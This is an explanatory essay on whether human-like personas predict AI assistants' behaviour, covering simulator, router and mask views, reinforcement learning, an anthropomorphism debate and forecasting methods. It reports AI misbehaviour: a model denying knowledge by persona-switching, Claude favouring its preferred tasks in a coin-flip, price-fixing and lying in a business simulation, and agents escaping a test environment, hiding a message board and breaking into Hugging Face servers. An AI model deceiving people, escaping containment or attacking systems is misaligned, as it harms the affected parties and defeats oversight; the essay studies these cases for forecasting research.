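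The method also depends on good guesses about the prompt. A vague description of an assistant with "a hidden intention" picked out the secretly harmful model, but also the owl-loving model, whose prompt mentioned no hidden intention. These behaviours came from instructions in a prompt, and an intention acquired in training might leave different traces.

### Simulator, router or mask

We can fully predict a model's behaviour from the Assistant's character only if nothing else in the network has goals of its own. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether this is true, and describe a range of views.

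At one end of the range of views, the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system. It works out what the Assistant would probably do and has no aims of its own, so all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the Assistant or another character. Someone who fully understood these characters would never be surprised by a goal the system pursued.

At the other end is the view that the network is itself an agent and the Assistant is a mask it wears. Its proponents often draw the network as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. The agent's aims need not resemble a person's, and it could drop the mask in an unfamiliar situation. Previously reliable forecasts about the Assistant would then fail without warning, possibly when they mattered most.

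On an intermediate view, post-training adds a simple mechanism, or *router*, that chooses among personas. If a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to switch personas until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then behave as if engagement were its goal, even though no persona needs to have that goal.

Marks and colleagues give an example that resembles the "I don't know" case. A base model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the user gets a false impression even though no character has lied. A tester could distinguish the two cases by asking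 about a 2022 election immediately after the Olympics question. Alice would know the result, but Bob, if he is still answering, would not.

The coin-flip experiment shows how hard it is to choose between these views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured whichever result led to a task it prefers, while its base model typically did not, so the post-trained network is not a purely neutral simulator. A defender of the simulator view can reply that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. On the mask view, the network has preferences of its own that match the Assistant's. A third explanation is that the network has learned to write stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants.

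A variation in which the coin decides what another person has to do, in a text without an AI, might help narrow down the explanation. If the preference remained, leaked traits would be the likelier explanation. If it disappeared, the network's predictions would seem to depend on what the Assistant will have to do.

Sometimes a model stops behaving like the Assistant altogether. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, as it might appear in a program, and the model continued the program. Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked assistants to repeat a word such as "company" many times, and some eventually produced text resembling pretraining documents. Nobody could have forecast either result from the Assistant's personality, though someone who thought about which documents contain such text might have forecast the first. These cases look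 more like a text predictor losing track of which document it is continuing than like an agent that had been pretending to be the Assistant.

There is also disagreement about whether the Assistant is just one character among many. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* reports an exchange in which the philosopher David Chalmers argued that Claude does not play the Assistant but "realizes" it. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model, asked what the network is then doing when it writes lines for John F. Kennedy. The essay answers that the Assistant fits the model's actual situation better than Kennedy does. A model writing as an AI assistant finds the users and programming tools it expects, but a model writing as Kennedy can't sign a bill or telephone his wife.

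If that is right, training with real tools should gradually correct an assistant's false ideas about itself, and the assistant should claim less often to own a laptop or wear a blazer. Traits that can't be checked against reality, such as a sense of humour, could remain as the developer and the pretraining text made them.

### Reinforcement learning and strategies without a human author

Reinforcement learning is the most serious reason to doubt that human likeness will predict what future models do. Marks and colleagues themselves point to Silver and colleagues (2017), whose networks started from random numbers and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games. Those networks had no personas to draw on, so rewards alone can produce skilled, goal-directed behaviour. A language model starts from human text, but enough reinforcement learning might make its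 behaviour much less humanlike.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the persona theory works now but argues that it will fail. A model that reasons at length may propose an answer, write "wait", propose another and choose the best. This search needs no particular character, though a persona can still affect which answers the model proposes and accepts. In the essay's example, a friendly robot on its way to the coffee machine won't choose to kick a baby aside. But as rewards make the search more efficient, and the model more capable than anyone in its training text, there are fewer human examples of what such a character would do.

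Some of the evidence already described supports this. The goblin habit grew because of a reward. In Binz and colleagues' experiments, the gap between how well base and post-trained Qwen models predicted people widened with each generation. But neither example shows a strategy that no person could have thought of. Marks and colleagues mention a business simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A system that had learned only from rewards might do this, but an unscrupulous human seller might too.

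Marks and colleagues reply that they did not find the persona theory a weaker guide to assistants' behaviour over 2025, even though developers greatly increased post-training that year. They expect this because a network that can already write as many kinds of people can pursue goals in conversation by doing so, and training will tend to adapt that ability before building something new, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. The crosscoder comparison in the section on network internals gives this some support, since reinforcement learning created fewer new features than training on worked examples did.

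The claim about 2025 is an unmeasured impression from the people who named the theory, and it doesn't cover models trained in 2026. Marks and colleagues find it plausible that the theory will stay as useful as it has been, but also that it will become much less useful, for instance if post-training keeps growing or if developers train models on tasks far from any human role, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor readings. Developers could test this by writing persona-based forecasts for a fixed set of situations and scoring them at successive checkpoints during reinforcement learning. If the objection is right, accuracy should fall as training goes on.

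### The argument over human terms

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's test environment, set up a hidden message board and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), investigators who studied 70,000 of the agents' messages found them recruiting one another, assigning tasks and sacrificing themselves for the group. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident as the rise and fall of three "civilizations", which started an argument about whether anyone should describe software this way.

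The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to describing agents in human terms, saying that they follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* gives two further reasons for his objection. Such terms could distract people from the poor containment that let the agents out, and could persuade some people that AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights.

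The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) takes the other side in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. Goedecke argues that treating agents as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as "stochastic parrots", a common phrase for programs that merely recombine text. The agents cooperated, divided into planners and workers, and sometimes argued or refused to help. Groups of people often do the same, whereas someone who thinks of the agents as ordinary programs needs a new explanation for each behaviour. Goedecke adds that human terms don't imply consciousness, since we also say that Hamlet wants justice. Goedecke also holds OpenAI responsible for the break-in whether or not the agents are described in human terms.

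The two are partly answering different questions. Seth's worries about blame and legal rights could be justified even if describing models in human terms let us predict their behaviour very well. His comparison with water is less helpful for prediction, because we can tell where water will go from the shape of the slope, but nobody can tell what an agent will do next by reading its code.

Goedecke's argument has a gap too. One of his examples is the chess program Stockfish, whose moves are easier to understand if we say that it is trying to protect its king. This is true even though Stockfish is not at all like a person. The example supports the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system by the goals and beliefs that would make sense of its actions. A forecaster can do this without assuming the goals are human.

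Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide a scored test of this stance. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as patients who might have kidney disease, and asked about each case in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, a bet, or a choice under stated costs. From a model's answers to some prompts, they inferred a single number *z*, its "belief" that the patient had the disease, and used it to predict the other answers:

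$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha + \beta\left[\ln\frac{z}{1-z} - \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right]$$

The number τ is the belief at which an ideal decision-maker would start to act. If missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one, τ is one third. For the most capable models, the formula ranked the outcomes of two cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. It remained accurate for types of decision and subject areas that it had not been fitted to. Weaker models were much less predictable.

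The word "belief" is useful for predicting what a capable model will do, at least in decisions with two possible states of the world. But capable models were also less affected by how a question framed the same decision, which is well known to sway people. These models are easy to describe in terms of beliefs partly because they are more consistent than people.

The economist Christian Catalini, one of the critics whom Axios quotes, thinks the agents in the Hugging Face incident were solving the kind of problem that their developers had repeatedly trained them on. This is the strongest alternative to Goedecke's explanation. Both explanations predict that agents will cooperate wherever cooperation improves the result, but they differ more over self-sacrifice. People sometimes sacrifice themselves for a group, but rarely to help it do well on a test, whereas training that rewards a group's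 score could easily produce this behaviour. Testing whether agents still sacrifice themselves after training that rewards only individual results would help distinguish the two explanations.

Costa (2026), in *The Ghost in the Grammar*, argues that terms such as "intention" and "persona" influence how AI safety researchers build their tests, as well as how they interpret them. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) argues more mildly that human comparisons have often been productive, as with step-by-step reasoning, but that researchers may not notice when these comparisons limit the hypotheses they consider. Researchers who built a test around human motives such as revenge or ambition would probably never have found the goblins.

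### Making a forecast in practice

A forecaster who has settled on a character should still vary the wording of the test. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models' answers to moral scenarios did not always keep matching people's answers when the researchers reworded the scenarios. A result from one wording may therefore depend mostly on that wording.

Repeated runs matter as well, but they can't replace different wordings. Suppose a tester uses *m* wordings with *n* runs each, the average rate of some behaviour is *p*, and the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the tester's estimate is

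$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p) - \sigma^2}{mn}$$

If *p* is 20% and σ is 10 percentage points, 100 runs of one wording give a typical error of about 11 points. Splitting those 100 runs evenly across 20 wordings reduces the typical error to about 4.5 points.

Prompts used to predict a model's behaviour should resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) simulated a model's deployment before its release. The simulation gave informative estimates of how often the model later misbehaved, and these were better than estimates from conversations selected to provoke bad behaviour. Outside researchers can do something similar with public collections of chats.

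Finally, a model's intentions and abilities need separate forecasts. Marks and colleagues expect an assistant to have human-like intentions but accept that the network may fail to carry them out, as when a model that is good at mathematics states that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. People are poor judges of such gaps. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven doctoral students in the field predicted models' test scores from descriptions of the tests. Their average error was 19.6 points, hardly better than the 21.7 points from guessing the average score every time.

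Predicting a model's abilities from human behaviour is difficult partly because a person's success at one task is good evidence that they can do related tasks, while a model's success often isn't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a model that can define a metaphor correctly but fails to recognise one in a text. It is also possible to underestimate a model that fails a test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model that could not answer a test about other people's false beliefs in the required format, although the probabilities it gave the possible answers suggested that it had the ability being tested.

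When the assistant says "I don't know" about its system prompt, the developer should first give it permission to reveal the prompt and ask for it in several wordings. If the assistant then repeats the prompt accurately, its earlier denial was false and the forecast about lying applies. If it can't, "I don't know" may have been true.
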